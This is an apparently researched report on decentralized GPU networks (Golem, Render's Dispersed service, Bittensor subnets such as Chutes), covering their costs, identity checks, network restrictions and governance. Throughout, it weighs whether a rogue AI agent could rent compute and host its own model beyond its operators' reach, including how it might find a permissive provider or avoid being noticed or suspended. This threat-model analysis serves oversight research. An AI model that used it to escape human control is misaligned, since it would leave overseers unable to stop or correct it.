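By default, a Golem job can't reach most of the internet. According to Golem Network's *Outbound Networking*, each provider starts with a whitelist of permitted addresses that Golem Factory maintains. The documentation's example list has 23 entries. Most belong to Golem itself, software repositories such as GitHub and Docker Hub, or services that connect programs to blockchains. The list doesn't include any search engine, email service or commercial AI model, or Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open-weight models.

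The rule exists to protect providers. Golem Factory's design document explains that a job's internet traffic passes through the provider's operating system, so if a job attacked a website, the attack would appear to come from the provider. Golem's documentation compares allowing all traffic to running an exit node on Tor, an anonymity network. An exit node's owner passes strangers' traffic to the public internet under their own address, and may have to answer for what those strangers do.

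Providers can edit the list, block all outside traffic or allow all of it. According to the documentation, allowing everything may bring in more jobs. Golem publishes the default setting but not how many providers have changed it, so an agent's operator couldn't know in advance how many machines were suitable.

A requestor that needs internet access must attach a manifest that declares every address the job will contact, and the provider's software blocks the rest. Golem Network's *Accessing the Internet from Golem providers* says that providers can set different rules for different requestors, such as wider access for those whose certificate they trust. A certificate shows that several jobs come from the same signer, but it needn't give the signer's legal identity. New providers trust only Golem Factory's certificate. Other requestors need individual providers to agree to wider access, and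 Golem Network's *Enabling Outbound Networking for Golem dApps* warns that a job whose certificate no provider trusts stays pending indefinitely. Golem Network recommends that requestors describe their needs on a public chat channel, where providers can weigh the extra income against the security risk.

A rogue agent could therefore rent a machine on Golem without showing ID, but to use the open web from it, the agent would normally need a provider who had chosen to allow that. Some providers would probably agree without asking many questions, but others would want to know what the job was for, a check that Akash's standard bidding software doesn't make.

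The restriction matters much less for running a model, because inference needs no internet connection once the weights are on the machine. Under the default rules, a requestor could put an open-weight model in the image and send it prompts over the private network. Golem would then supply little more than GPU time, because the agent's control program needs the internet and would have to run on the requestor's own computer or a server rented elsewhere. Whoever controlled that machine could stop the agent.

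### Golem's GPUs in 2026

Golem was late to support GPUs. It added support for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on GPUs, in 2022, and began a public GPU beta in January 2024. In September 2024, it announced a first version of Golem-Workers, an API for renting CPUs and GPUs directly. A partnership with the company GamerHash was meant to add gamers' graphics cards to the network through Windows software that would accept only AI jobs.

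Since then, Golem has announced little about GPUs. The AI roadmap in Golem Network's *Democratizing Open-Source AI Development for Every Visionary* was still dated September 30, 2024, and much of the project's recent news concerns Arkiv, a database layer for Ethereum. Golem commissioned a security review of the provider software in 2026, reasoning that AI now makes vulnerabilities faster to find. The network is evidently still operating, but GPU rental no longer looks like its main project.

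The most serious recent test of Golem's GPU market came from Salad, which runs a commercial cloud on consumer GPUs, mostly in people's homes. In January 2026, a press release on Chainwire (2026) announced that Salad would mirror part of its commercial workload on Golem to find out whether the network could support the same range of customers and jobs. The integration ended on March 20, 2026, according to a notice in an archived Salad code repository. The following month, Salad joined Render instead. Salad may have switched for purely commercial reasons, so the move isn't evidence that the test failed. But Golem lost a partner with far more GPU customers than Golem itself appears to have.

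There is no reliable current figure for how many GPUs Golem has. Golem Network's statistics page counts the providers working on a job at a given moment and doesn't break them down by hardware. Older documentation has an example with 521 providers online, but its other sample data date from 2021, before Golem supported CUDA. The hardware Golem advertises is mostly consumer cards, which it describes as powerful enough for many AI models.

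Whether a job can use several GPUs depends on where they are. Golem's AI page has a table showing which tasks decentralized GPU networks can handle. It lists training as available on several GPUs in one machine, or on machines with a fast connection inside a data centre, but unavailable on machines connected only by the internet. The table describes what is feasible on this type of network, so Golem providers may not have a multi-GPU machine for rent on any particular day. Golem's roadmap scheduled a beta test of multi-GPU machines for 2024.

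Golem doesn't ask customers or providers for identity documents. It advertises "permissionless access" to both, and each needs little more than the software and a wallet. As with Akash, the exchange where a customer buys the crypto token may still know who the customer is.

Any provider can refuse a requestor or switch off a running job, and the requestor can then look for another provider. Damian and colleagues observe that Amazon's cloud suspends accounts that host illegal content or launch attacks, but that it is unclear what happens after illegal use on the decentralized networks they examined. Golem has no central customer account to suspend, but Golem Factory still has influence through the default whitelist and the certificate that comes with the software. Golem also no longer allows software versions older than 0.17.7 on the network, so an agent that acted as its own requestor would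 have to keep its copy up to date.

### Render's 3D origins

OTOY, a graphics software company, founded Render in 2017 and launched it in 2020, according to DEXTools' *What Is Render Network (RNDR/RENDER)?*. In late 2023, Render moved its crypto token, RENDER, from Ethereum to Solana.

Rendering a 3D scene means computing how it looks from a given viewpoint, including reflections and shadows. Films usually need 24 images, or frames, per second. A computer can normally render each frame without waiting for the others, so a network can spread one film over hundreds of GPUs that never communicate, and a home internet connection is fast enough. According to Dispersed, Render's newer AI service, the Render network had rendered more than 78 million frames by August 2026, or about 900 hours of film at 24 frames per second. That total is clear evidence of demand, but it doesn't measure how much GPU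 time customers bought, because a frame can take anywhere from seconds to hours to render.

The customer exports a scene from a 3D program in the ORBX format and uploads it. Render Network's guides describe settings for the minimum GPU memory and the maximum number of GPUs. Studios can automate the process through a desktop application, which also tracks the jobs and retrieves the finished frames. Render then distributes the work itself, unlike Akash, where the customer chooses among bids. Own Your Mind, an unofficial assessment, describes the routing and reputation software as closed source and owned by OTOY. If so, outsiders can't check how Render chooses a machine, and nobody else could easily take over if OTOY stopped maintaining the system.

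This rendering service is much narrower than a general-purpose server, because the customer supplies a scene and Render supplies the program that processes it. An agent could use it to render a film, but not to run its own model or control program.

Render uses a system called burn and mint, which separates what customers pay from what GPU owners earn. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, the network takes a $5 fee on a $100 job and permanently destroys $95 worth of its token, RENDER. It pays the owners in newly created RENDER. The network could create up to 9.1 million tokens in the first year, while it destroyed just over 1 million for customers' jobs in 2025. The two figures may not cover the same period, but they suggest that owners' earnings depend heavily on newly created RENDER. GPUs may therefore stay on the network even when few customers want them,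 as long as RENDER keeps its price.

### Dispersed, Render's AI service

Dispersed accepts general programs. It started as the Render Compute Network after the Render community approved two proposals. The customer packages a program in a container, much as on Akash, and starts it through an API. Dispersed's *Secure, On-Demand Compute for AI Jobs* promises that any workload will run if it needs a GPU and fits in a container, and its examples include language model inference, training and "agentic automation". The artist MHX used both of Render's services, running the 3D program Houdini in a container on Dispersed and then sending the resulting scenes to the original network for rendering.

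Dispersed starts a machine when a job arrives and releases it when the job ends. It offers no persistent access, so an agent would have to keep its notes and files elsewhere. Dispersed suits short jobs, such as summarising a thousand documents, better than a program that waits days for a reply to an email. An operator could start the agent afresh for each task, but something outside Dispersed would have to trigger each start.

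Dispersed restricts jobs' internet access far less than Golem does. Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators* warns GPU owners that jobs can use anything the owner's computer can reach over the network. It also describes the containers as isolated, but that isolation evidently doesn't extend to network access. Dispersed (2026) also warns in its terms for operators that customers may gain administrative control of the machine, and lists ransomware, identity theft and permanent hardware damage among the risks. It recommends using a dedicated computer on a separate network. That setup may well limit what a job can reach, but an owner who installs the software on a home computer could expose the rest of the household's network to a stranger's program.

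The customer needs an account. The user terms that Dispersed (2026) published in May require customers to be at least 18, have the legal capacity to accept the terms, and keep a valid payment method on file, normally a card or something similar. An agent can't truthfully meet the age and capacity conditions, so a person or company has to take responsibility for the account. These conditions don't amount to a document check, however, and Dispersed's terms for operators warn GPU owners that nobody promises to have vetted the customers, some of whom may be "bad actors". The payment method is probably Dispersed's strongest evidence of most customers' identity.

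Owners in many countries supply the GPUs, but one organisation, the Render Network Foundation, registered in the Cayman Islands, represents the network and controls access to them. The user terms let the Foundation or the GPU's owner suspend a customer at once if either suspects improper use, "in their sole and absolute discretion". Customers may run only authorised jobs and connect only to machines the Foundation has authorised. The Foundation can also end a job at any time. It then emails the customer, and gives a refund if the customer did nothing wrong. Customers rejected by the Foundation lose access to every machine on Dispersed, whereas on Akash they could ask another provider.

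It is less clear who would notice a rogue agent. The operator terms make each GPU owner responsible for monitoring what customers do on the machine, but forbid the owner to capture or keep any data, network traffic or processes from a job. An owner could perhaps see that a program was contacting thousands of websites and report it, but would break the rules by saving a record of the traffic. Owners also have little commercial reason to look closely, because an interrupted job earns nothing and lowers their reputation score.

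### The GPUs behind Render

The Foundation also decides who may supply GPUs to Dispersed. Owners apply to a waiting list with the results of a benchmark and an internet speed test. The requirements in Render Network's *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ* include at least 64 gigabytes of RAM, 2 terabytes of disk space and an Nvidia card between the RTX 3050 and the RTX 5090, the top gaming model. Dispersed accepted owners only in the United States and Canada until May 2026, when it opened the list to the rest of the world and added support for Windows (Dispersed, 2026).

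Dispersed advertises 10,000 GPU nodes online, which would be about ten times as many GPUs as Akash had in 2025. No independent count confirms the number, and it is weak evidence of use because Dispersed pays owners for keeping a GPU available as well as for completing jobs. The company also reports that usage tripled every week in March 2026. Four weeks of such growth would multiply usage by 81, but without a starting figure, the total could still be small.

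The Dispersed website also advertises a 99.99% uptime guarantee, but the user terms provide the service "as is" and do not promise uninterrupted use. The site displays "90%" beside "Cost vs Hyperscalers" without explaining whether customers pay 90% of a large cloud company's price or 90% less. Allen and colleagues call for more rigorous cost comparisons between decentralized AI services and centralized ones, and find that decentralized infrastructure has not yet gained real adoption among mainstream AI developers.

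Salad is the largest addition to Render's supply. Miles, who founded and runs Salad, claims in *RNP-023 Approved* that the company has 60,000 daily active machines in more than 180 countries. Salad is to become an exclusive part of the Render network in three stages. First, GPU owners will be able to receive rewards in RENDER. Next, customers will be able to pay in RENDER. Finally, all of Salad's transactions will go through Render's burn-and-mint system.

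The integration changes payments much more than computing. Miles promises that Salad's cloud products will work exactly as before, so customers will still reach those 60,000 machines through Salad. Salad's *Terms & Conditions* page includes a separate agreement for cloud customers, updated in September 2026, and a link for reporting abuse. Adding Salad's machines to Render's total would therefore overstate how much hardware a customer could use without a company's consent.

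For large models, the number of machines matters less than how they are connected. Dispersed can start many containers at once, which works well when each GPU can hold a complete copy of a model and answer separate prompts. The gaming cards on its approved list have at most 32 gigabytes of memory each, so a model that needs more would have to run on several linked cards. Dispersed advertises training on distributed GPUs, but it doesn't require owners to have a fast link between cards, and it accepts machines with a single GPU, so a customer can't assume that one job will get several linked GPUs. The rendering network's maximum-GPU setting doesn't help, because it controls how many cards divide up the frames of a scene.

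### Anonymous access and useful access

Golem has no identity checks and would accept an agent with only a wallet and some GLM, but under the default rules that agent couldn't open an ordinary web page, send an email or use a commercial model. Dispersed requires an account and a responsible adult, but its jobs can use the internet connection of the machine they run on. Limiting a search to networks without identity checks would therefore exclude Dispersed, although it is technically the better host for a complete agent.

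Golem's restriction depends on separate decisions by thousands of providers at most, and an agent could get around it by finding just one with a suitable GPU who decides that the extra income is worth the risk. On Dispersed, no GPU owner can admit a customer the Foundation has excluded, however much that customer offers to pay.

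## Bittensor: inference sold through subnets

On Akash, Golem and Render, a GPU runs a job because a customer pays for it. Bittensor's blockchain instead creates a crypto token, TAO, and distributes it to people whose AI work other participants rate highly, whether or not a customer paid for that work. Allen and colleagues describe Bittensor as a language for defining new commodity markets that share one token. Computing is only one of these commodities, and other groups on Bittensor forecast the price of Bitcoin or design molecules for new drugs. An agent's operator therefore can't order a GPU from Bittensor itself and has to buy from one of the businesses that use Bittensor to pay their suppliers.

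### How a subnet pays its miners

Bittensor is divided into 128 subnets, which are unrelated to the Internet Computer's subnets. In each one, miners compete at a particular kind of work, such as answering prompts on their GPUs, under rules that the subnet's owner writes. Validators test and score the miners. An algorithm called Yuma Consensus then combines the scores and distributes newly created crypto tokens, known as emissions. According to Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, miners receive 41% of a subnet's emissions, validators 41%, and the subnet's owner the remaining 18%.

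A validator could cheat by giving a friend's machine a high score. To limit this, Yuma Consensus weights each validator's scores by its stake, the crypto tokens that it and its backers have locked up, and then cuts off scores that are too generous. The cut-off for miner j is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake would support:

$$\overline{W_j} = \max\Bigl\{\,w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge 0.5\Bigr\}$$

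Here S<sub>i</sub> is validator i's share of the stake and W<sub>ij</sub> is its score for miner j. Suppose a subnet has two miners, three validators and 100 crypto tokens to give out. Validators A and B test the miners honestly. Validator C secretly owns miner 2 and gives it the whole score.

| Validator | Stake | Score for miner 1 | Score for miner 2 | Validator's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
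| A | 40% | 0.8, cut to 0.7 | 0.2 | 18 |
| B | 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 1.0, cut to 0.3 | 3 |

B and C, which together hold 60% of the stake, both gave miner 2 at least 0.3. Only C, with 20%, gave it more, so the cut-off is 0.3. After the cuts, miner 1's weighted score is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.56, and miner 2's is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26. Of the 41 crypto tokens for miners, miner 1 receives 28 and miner 2 receives 13. Without the cuts, miner 2 would have received about 16.

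The validators' payments depend on how closely their scores match the consensus over time. The table assumes the strongest penalty for exaggeration and scores that have stayed the same for a while. C has a fifth of the stake but earns only 7% of the validators' share. A earns less than B, although A may have measured the miners more accurately. *Yuma Consensus*, Bittensor's own description of the mechanism, calls it "subjective" because it rewards validators for agreeing with one another.

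The protection also depends on who has most of the stake. If C had 60% and A and B had 20% each, the cut-off for miner 1 would fall to zero, and miner 2 would receive all 41 crypto tokens.

### Chutes

Chutes, subnet 64, is the best-known subnet that sells inference. Customers pay by the token to use open-weight models through an OpenAI-compatible API. In August 2026, input prices ran from about 2 cents per million tokens for a small Mistral model to $3 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's output tokens cost $15 per million. Customers can also deploy their own code or rent a private model by the hour.

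Customers contract with Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware company. According to its starter guide, new users can sign up through Google or GitHub, or choose a username and receive a login credential. Chutes accepts cards and bank transfers through the payment company Stripe, and also takes TAO. A Bittensor wallet is optional. The guide's sign-up steps include no document check, so a customer who pays in TAO may reveal little about who they are, but the company can still close their account.

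Chutes' *Terms of Service*, updated in November 2026, require customers to be adults and to give accurate account information. The company screens accounts and payments for sanctions and may use IP addresses to do this. The terms forbid many uses, including malware, unauthorised intrusion, fraud, spam and using several accounts to avoid limits. The company doesn't monitor all use or read prompts in advance, but it investigates credible reports and can suspend an account at once if its use creates a risk to anyone. A rogue agent might go unnoticed for a long time if nobody complained about it, but if it attacked other people's computers, the victims could complain to the company.

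Independent miners supply the hardware. Agar, who writes for the company, lists Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and reports that the first B200 and B300 machines have joined. These are much more powerful than the gaming cards common on Golem and Dispersed. In *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, Agar also announces that the whole platform has moved to secure hardware, meant to stop miners from reading customers' prompts.

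In August, the starter guide stated that every model ran this way. The November terms describe two kinds of model. Confidential models run on secure hardware supplied through the subnet. All others are "Standard Models", which an outside inference company may run on its own machines, possibly in Asia. A customer who chooses a standard model may get an answer produced without any Bittensor miner. The outside company can filter the prompt or require Chutes to cut the customer off without notice.

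Even with a confidential model, the customer does not deal directly with the miners. Requests go to the company's API, and the company runs the validator. Agar mentions that this validator uses AlloyDB, a Google database. A court could stop the service by ordering the Delaware company to close it, without identifying any miners.

People at Chutes see this as a temporary arrangement. Khan (2026) writes in *Last Week in Chutes* that "Chutes.ai is not the network" and describes the company as one service provider on it. They plan a federation of providers in countries such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, all using the same GPUs and each following local law. If one country restricted a model, the provider there would pass its access to a provider elsewhere that could lawfully offer it. That would make a model harder to withdraw worldwide. But customers would still need some company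 to accept them, and Khan acknowledges that the network has yet to grow beyond one operating company.

Chutes mainly supplies the model, so an agent's control program normally has to run somewhere else. The company is still developing secure machines without GPUs, and Agar names agents as one possible use. In one of the attacks he describes, a miner passes the security check on a genuine machine and then redirects the customer's connection to a different one.

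### Targon and Lium

Targon, subnet 4, rents out machines instead of selling inference. It offers confidential H200 GPUs and CPUs, according to the newsletter TAO Times. Lium, another subnet, also rents out GPUs. A rented machine can run the control program as well as the model, so both services are closer to Akash than to Chutes.

Bittensor resembles Akash only to a limited extent, though, because its blockchain handles miners' scores and payments but not customers' orders and leases. A subnet that wants to sell computing has to set up its own sales platform, and whoever runs it decides which customers to serve and how they can pay.

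### Revenue and emissions

Chutes' revenue was between $440,000 and $500,000 a month from January to May 2026, and between $375,000 and $390,000 a month from June to August, according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto projects. Growth had evidently stalled, since TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth* had already put revenue at an annual rate of about $6 million, or $500,000 a month, in October 2025.

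Over the same period, the subnet received far more in emissions. Own Your Mind, citing the research firm Pine Analytics, reports that it received about 518 TAO a day in March 2026. That is 14.4% of the 3,600 TAO that Bittensor creates daily, close to the 14.77% on Learn Bittensor's *Chutes* page. BlockEden.xyz (2026) values a year of all Bittensor's emissions at about $360 million, which implies the price used in the table, about $274 per TAO.

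| Chutes | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to March 2026 | $5.6 million |
| Revenue, June to August 2026 | $4.6 million |
| Revenue from outside customers, as Pine Analytics estimated in March 2026 | $1.3–2.4 million |
| Emissions at 518 TAO a day | about $52 million |
| Miners' 41% of those emissions | about $21 million |

Only the miners supply GPUs, so the last row is the fairest comparison. In early 2026, miners received nearly four times as much in emissions as customers paid Chutes, or at least nine times as much if Pine's lower revenue estimate is right.

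Part of the gap between the two revenue figures may come from customers within Bittensor. TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS* reports that Affine, subnet 120, provides about 10% of Chutes' revenue and that several other subnets are also customers. If those subnets pay with money from their own emissions, Chutes' revenue indirectly includes some of the same subsidy. A proposal called Gamma would let subnets spend part of their emissions on computing from other subnets, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). Chutes' revenue could then rise without any new outside customers.

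Supporters give a much larger figure for the whole network. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) claims that users paid subnets $43 million in the first quarter of 2026 and names Chutes as the standout. But DefiLlama's figures for Chutes add up to $1.4 million for that quarter, about 3% of the total. Either other subnets had about $42 million in sales, which would make Chutes an odd standout, or the total includes something besides customers' payments. DefiLlama's monthly figures for a single service are more credible evidence than BlockEden.xyz's total.

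Chutes' usage is also disputed. Its supporters say it once processed 160 billion tokens in a day, but Own Your Mind suggests this figure may never have been accurate. The figure fits the company's other numbers. Agar (2026), in *From Volume to Value*, writes that each dollar of revenue corresponded to about 9.8 million tokens at the start of February. At February's average revenue of $16,600 a day, that comes to about 160 billion tokens a day. However, both figures probably come from the company, so their agreement shows only that its accounts are consistent.

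Much of that volume was free or sold at a loss. Agar lists 20 billion tokens a day from a sponsored free tier, 10 billion from free daily quotas, and 10 billion from a private model that cost nine times what it earned. Some companies used up to $6,400 worth of tokens through a $20 monthly subscription. After Chutes ended these arrangements, its token volume fell by 45% but its revenue fell by only a quarter.

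Agar's figures also allow a rough estimate of Chutes' size. He reports that revenue per GPU rose from $4.05 to $5.89 but doesn't give the period. He most likely means per day, because at $5.89 an hour Chutes would hardly need emissions. March revenue of about $14,200 a day would then imply about 2,400 GPUs, more than twice as many as Akash had in 2025. Each would earn about 25 cents an hour from customers.

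Decentralized training runs are further evidence that Bittensor can gather a lot of hardware. The largest one Allen and colleagues know of trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. But the research institute Epoch AI found that decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than those of leading AI companies, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*.

### What the subsidy does to the price

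Emissions let Chutes charge less than its computing costs. BlockEden.xyz reports that Chutes claims to be 85% cheaper than centralized cloud providers, and that an independent analysis found it would cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as centralized alternatives without the subsidy. If both comparisons are with the same competitors, which they may not be, customers were paying 4% to 9% of the full cost and emissions covered the rest.

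A price this heavily subsidized is very sensitive to the crypto market. Suppose it costs a miner $1.00 to process some number of tokens, and emissions cover 80 cents. The customer has to pay only 20 cents. If the crypto token loses half its value, emissions cover only 40 cents, and the customer's price has to triple to 60 cents, or the miner is better off renting the GPU to someone else.

Chutes' miners have seen the value of their pay fall while GPUs have become more expensive. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that a subnet pays miners a fixed number of its own crypto tokens, which people buy with TAO, so the value of their pay depends on the token's price. Chutes' token reached $104 in June 2025 and was worth about $11 in late November 2026. In TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, one of the service's developers recalls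 that emissions once secured H200 machines for about 77 cents an hour. By May 2026, that market had largely disappeared, and Chutes had about two-thirds fewer GPUs than in December.

The developer's remedies included higher prices and fewer models, and such changes can be sudden for customers. On August 17, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. On August 25, Khan listed the same model at 44 cents and $1.32. For an agent that reads ten tokens for every one it writes, the bill would have been 3.4 times as high. The company gave no reason with the new price, so the increase may have had more to do with demand or GPU costs than with emissions.

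The subsidy has no fixed end date. In December 2025, Bittensor halved the amount of TAO it creates each day, and further halvings will follow. A single subnet can lose its share much faster. Since November 2025, that share has depended on how much more TAO investors put into the subnet than they take out, averaged with a half-life of about 30 days. TAO Daily points out that this doesn't measure product quality. If new investment in a subnet stopped, the average would fall to a quarter of its previous level in two months. BTC-ECHO adds that subnets with net outflows receive nothing. A service with loyal customers could therefore lose most of its miners' income because investors had moved to another subnet.

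Barbaccia and colleagues make a related criticism of Bittensor and similar networks. They find that the value of the networks' crypto tokens is only weakly connected to customers' demand for the service. Many Chutes customers, for example, pay by card and never need to buy TAO.

Defenders reply that the subsidy is an investment. New businesses often sell below cost until they have enough customers, and emissions let a subnet attract GPUs before it has any revenue. Chutes's revenue per million tokens did rise 37.7% within about six weeks in early 2026. Mark Basa, who runs a site that tracks subnets, predicts in MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* that open competition will beat the largest AI companies on speed and cost. He also admits that some subnets have received millions in emissions and "built very little". Chutes has built a working service, but its revenue was lower in August than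 in January, and that revenue would have to grow several times over to replace what miners received from emissions in early 2026.

### Who controls Bittensor

According to Blockworks, the Rao Foundation owns all the machines that produce Bittensor's blocks and also develops its core software. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves works at the foundation. Subnet validators don't produce blocks. The system is called proof of authority, because only approved machines can add a block.

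A group of three called the Triumvirate has the power to change the blockchain. Any two of its members can pause the chain or install new software, whereas changing Ethereum's rules takes a hard fork. Holders of TAO have no vote. The members are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which Steeves led until February 2026 and which hasn't published their names. Blockworks also lists members of a Senate made up of large stakeholders, but reports in a more detailed account that the blockchain's code contains no such body.

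Control over emissions has been concentrated too. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* explains that under the old system, the 64 validators with the most staked TAO decided how much each subnet received. Their votes were weighted by stake, so a far smaller group effectively decided. In February 2025, Bittensor began to let investors decide by buying into subnets. Anyone with TAO can now take part, which is the defenders' best evidence that the network is opening up, although larger holders still have more influence. Own Your Mind notes that a large share of emissions went to subnets run by one team, Rayon Labs, which built Chutes. The site calls this a concentration risk, but also "the system working as designed", since Rayon Labs' products have users.

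Defenders also point out that the founders didn't reserve any TAO for themselves at launch, that the code is open source, and that central control is meant to be temporary. The first two points are relevant to who profits from Bittensor, but they don't limit what the Triumvirate can do today. In June 2026, Steeves published a plan to decentralize the protocol fully by about December 2027, which would limit the Triumvirate's power if the developers carry it out.

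A pause wouldn't switch off any GPUs, and Chutes could probably keep answering prompts for a while, because the company handles its customers' accounts itself. But miners would stop receiving emissions, and customers' payments alone would cover only a fraction of what the miners' GPUs could earn elsewhere.

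## A worked budget for an agent that hosts its own model

An agent needn't depend on a company such as Chutes if its operator rents GPUs and runs an open-weight model on them. This costs anywhere from a few hundred dollars a month to more than $50,000. Two formulas give most of the bill:

$$\text{memory in GB} = \frac{P \times b}{8} + \text{working memory}$$

$$\text{rent per month} = n \times p \times 730$$

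P is the number of parameters in billions, b is the number of bits per parameter, n is the number of GPUs, and p is the hourly price of one GPU. An average month has 730 hours. Working memory mostly holds the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model saves for text it has already processed.

### A 27-billion-parameter model on one card

Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27.8 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 13.9 GB. Real files are bigger because developers leave some parts of the model at 16 bits. The version in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4* has 24.3 billion parameters at 4 bits and 3.45 billion at 16 bits, so it needs 24.3 × 0.5 + 3.45 × 2 = 19.1 GB. Runpod, a GPU rental company, puts a 4-bit copy at 17 to 18 GB. Either version fits in an RTX 4090's 24 GB and leaves about 5 to 7 GB for working memory.

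*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists a median rent of $0.48 an hour for an RTX 4090 in November 2026. Hosting the model around the clock therefore costs about $350 a month.

The card's memory also limits the speed. To produce a token, the GPU has to read almost all the weights, so the highest normal speed for one conversation is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *Inference & Performance* (2026) gives the 4090's bandwidth as 1,008 GB a second. With 17.5 GB of weights, that allows about 58 tokens a second, or about 150 million a month. The newer RTX 5090 could reach about 102 tokens a second and rents for $0.72 an hour.

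### A model with a trillion parameters

Mistral Large 4, released on November 5 (Mistral, 2026), has 1.05 trillion parameters, which would take up 525 GB at exactly 4 bits each. A realistic file would be larger. In *Self-Hosting Guide*, a post on Akash's blog, Narahari (2026) measures about 0.56 bytes per parameter for Kimi K3, which its developer released mostly in 4-bit form. At that density, Mistral Large 4 would take up about 590 GB.

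Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves 50 GB for the KV cache. That is enough for a million tokens on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which stores 27,648 bytes per token and so needs about 29 GB. Narahari calculates that a conventional design of the same size would need 4.8 TB. Eight H200s, with 1,128 GB, are a safer choice for long tasks.

At November's median of $3.92 an hour per GPU, eight H100s cost about $22,900 a month. At Akash's average price on November 3, $2.73 an hour according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), they cost $15,900. Akash's home page advertises H100s at $1.33 an hour, but the lowest bid Narahari reports for November 3 is $2.04. Microsoft's list price for a server with eight linked H100s comes to $71,800 a month.

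The largest affordable model isn't necessarily the best one. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, scores models on an index that combines nine tests. In its comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than Mistral Large 4 despite having about half as many parameters.

| Model | Index score | Weights at about 4 bits | GPUs | Median price per GPU-hour | Rent per month |
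|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 17–18 GB | 1 RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $350 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | about 300 GB | 4 H200s | $4.61 | $13,500 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | about 590 GB | 8 H100s | $3.92 | $22,900 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1,560 GB | 8 B300s | $9.32 | $54,400 |

The DeepSeek estimate assumes the same number of bytes per parameter as the company's previous Flash model. Sarı's medians include GPUs that owners rent out individually, so a server with four or eight linked GPUs may cost more than the table indicates.

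### Why the GPUs must be close together

Twenty-five RTX 4090s have enough memory for Mistral Large 4's weights. At $0.48 an hour each, they would cost $8,800 a month, far less than eight H100s. But they would have to exchange data for every token.

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Within a server, every layer is usually split among all the GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and the GPUs combine their parts about twice per layer before continuing. A model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs about 186 of these exchanges per token. GPUs with a fast direct link can finish an exchange in roughly 10 microseconds, so the exchanges add only about two milliseconds per token.

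Over the internet, the same exchange takes about a thousand times as long. *Parallax* (2025), a system for running models on scattered machines, used a test network of five RTX 5090 machines and two RTX 4090 machines in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them. At that delay, 186 exchanges would take almost two seconds per token.

A pipeline works better over slow connections. Each machine holds several consecutive layers and passes its result to the next machine, so it communicates once per token instead of twice per layer.

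| Arrangement | Exchanges per token | Delay per exchange | Waiting time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers split within one server | 186 | 10 microseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Layers split over the internet | 186 | 10 milliseconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Pipeline of 25 machines in data centres | 25 | 10 milliseconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Pipeline of 25 machines in homes | 25 | 40 milliseconds (assumed) | 1 second |

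At one token a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 17 minutes. Reading a prompt is limited instead by upload speed. If each token's intermediate result is 14 kilobytes, each machine sends 140 megabytes to the next for a 10,000-token prompt, which takes almost a minute on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

Software can recover some of this time. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, a system that compresses the intermediate results without losing information. BloomBee also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. One trip along the pipeline can then produce more than one token. A pipeline can also work on several conversations at once, which raises the total output but doesn't speed up any one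 answer.

Reliability is harder to fix. If each of 25 home machines is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 25 are available at once only 7% of the time. Spreading a model over many owners therefore makes it easier to interrupt, unless the operator also pays for spare machines at every stage.

This rules out most home hardware for trillion-parameter models, but not all of it. Willison (2025) reported in November that the developer Awni Hannun had run the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking on two Mac Studios at about 15 tokens a second. Each had 512 GB of memory, far more than a normal home computer has.

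Ordinary memory can also make up for a small graphics card. According to Narahari's self-hosting guide, a 3-bit copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which has 284 billion parameters, runs at about 11 tokens a second on a single RTX 4090 in a computer with at least 96 GB of RAM. This speed is possible because the model uses only 13 billion parameters per token. An agent that can wait therefore gets a much stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B on the same card. But 11 tokens a second produces only 29 million tokens a month, so at $350 a month the output costs about $12 per million tokens. AkashML sells output from the same model for 28 cents per million.

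### Sharing a machine with other customers

Hosted models are cheap because a GPU that has loaded a block of weights can apply it to dozens of customers' conversations almost as fast as to one. Lin and Zhang give the example of a 350-watt card that produces 100 tokens a second for a single user and 1,600 for a large batch. Batching cuts the electricity cost of a million tokens from 7.8 cents to half a cent. An agent that rents such a card for itself and holds one conversation at a time pays for a capacity of 1,600 tokens a second but uses only 100.

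Renting a GPU becomes cheaper than buying tokens above a certain volume:

$$V = \frac{\text{rent per month}}{p_{\text{out}} + r \, p_{\text{in}}}$$

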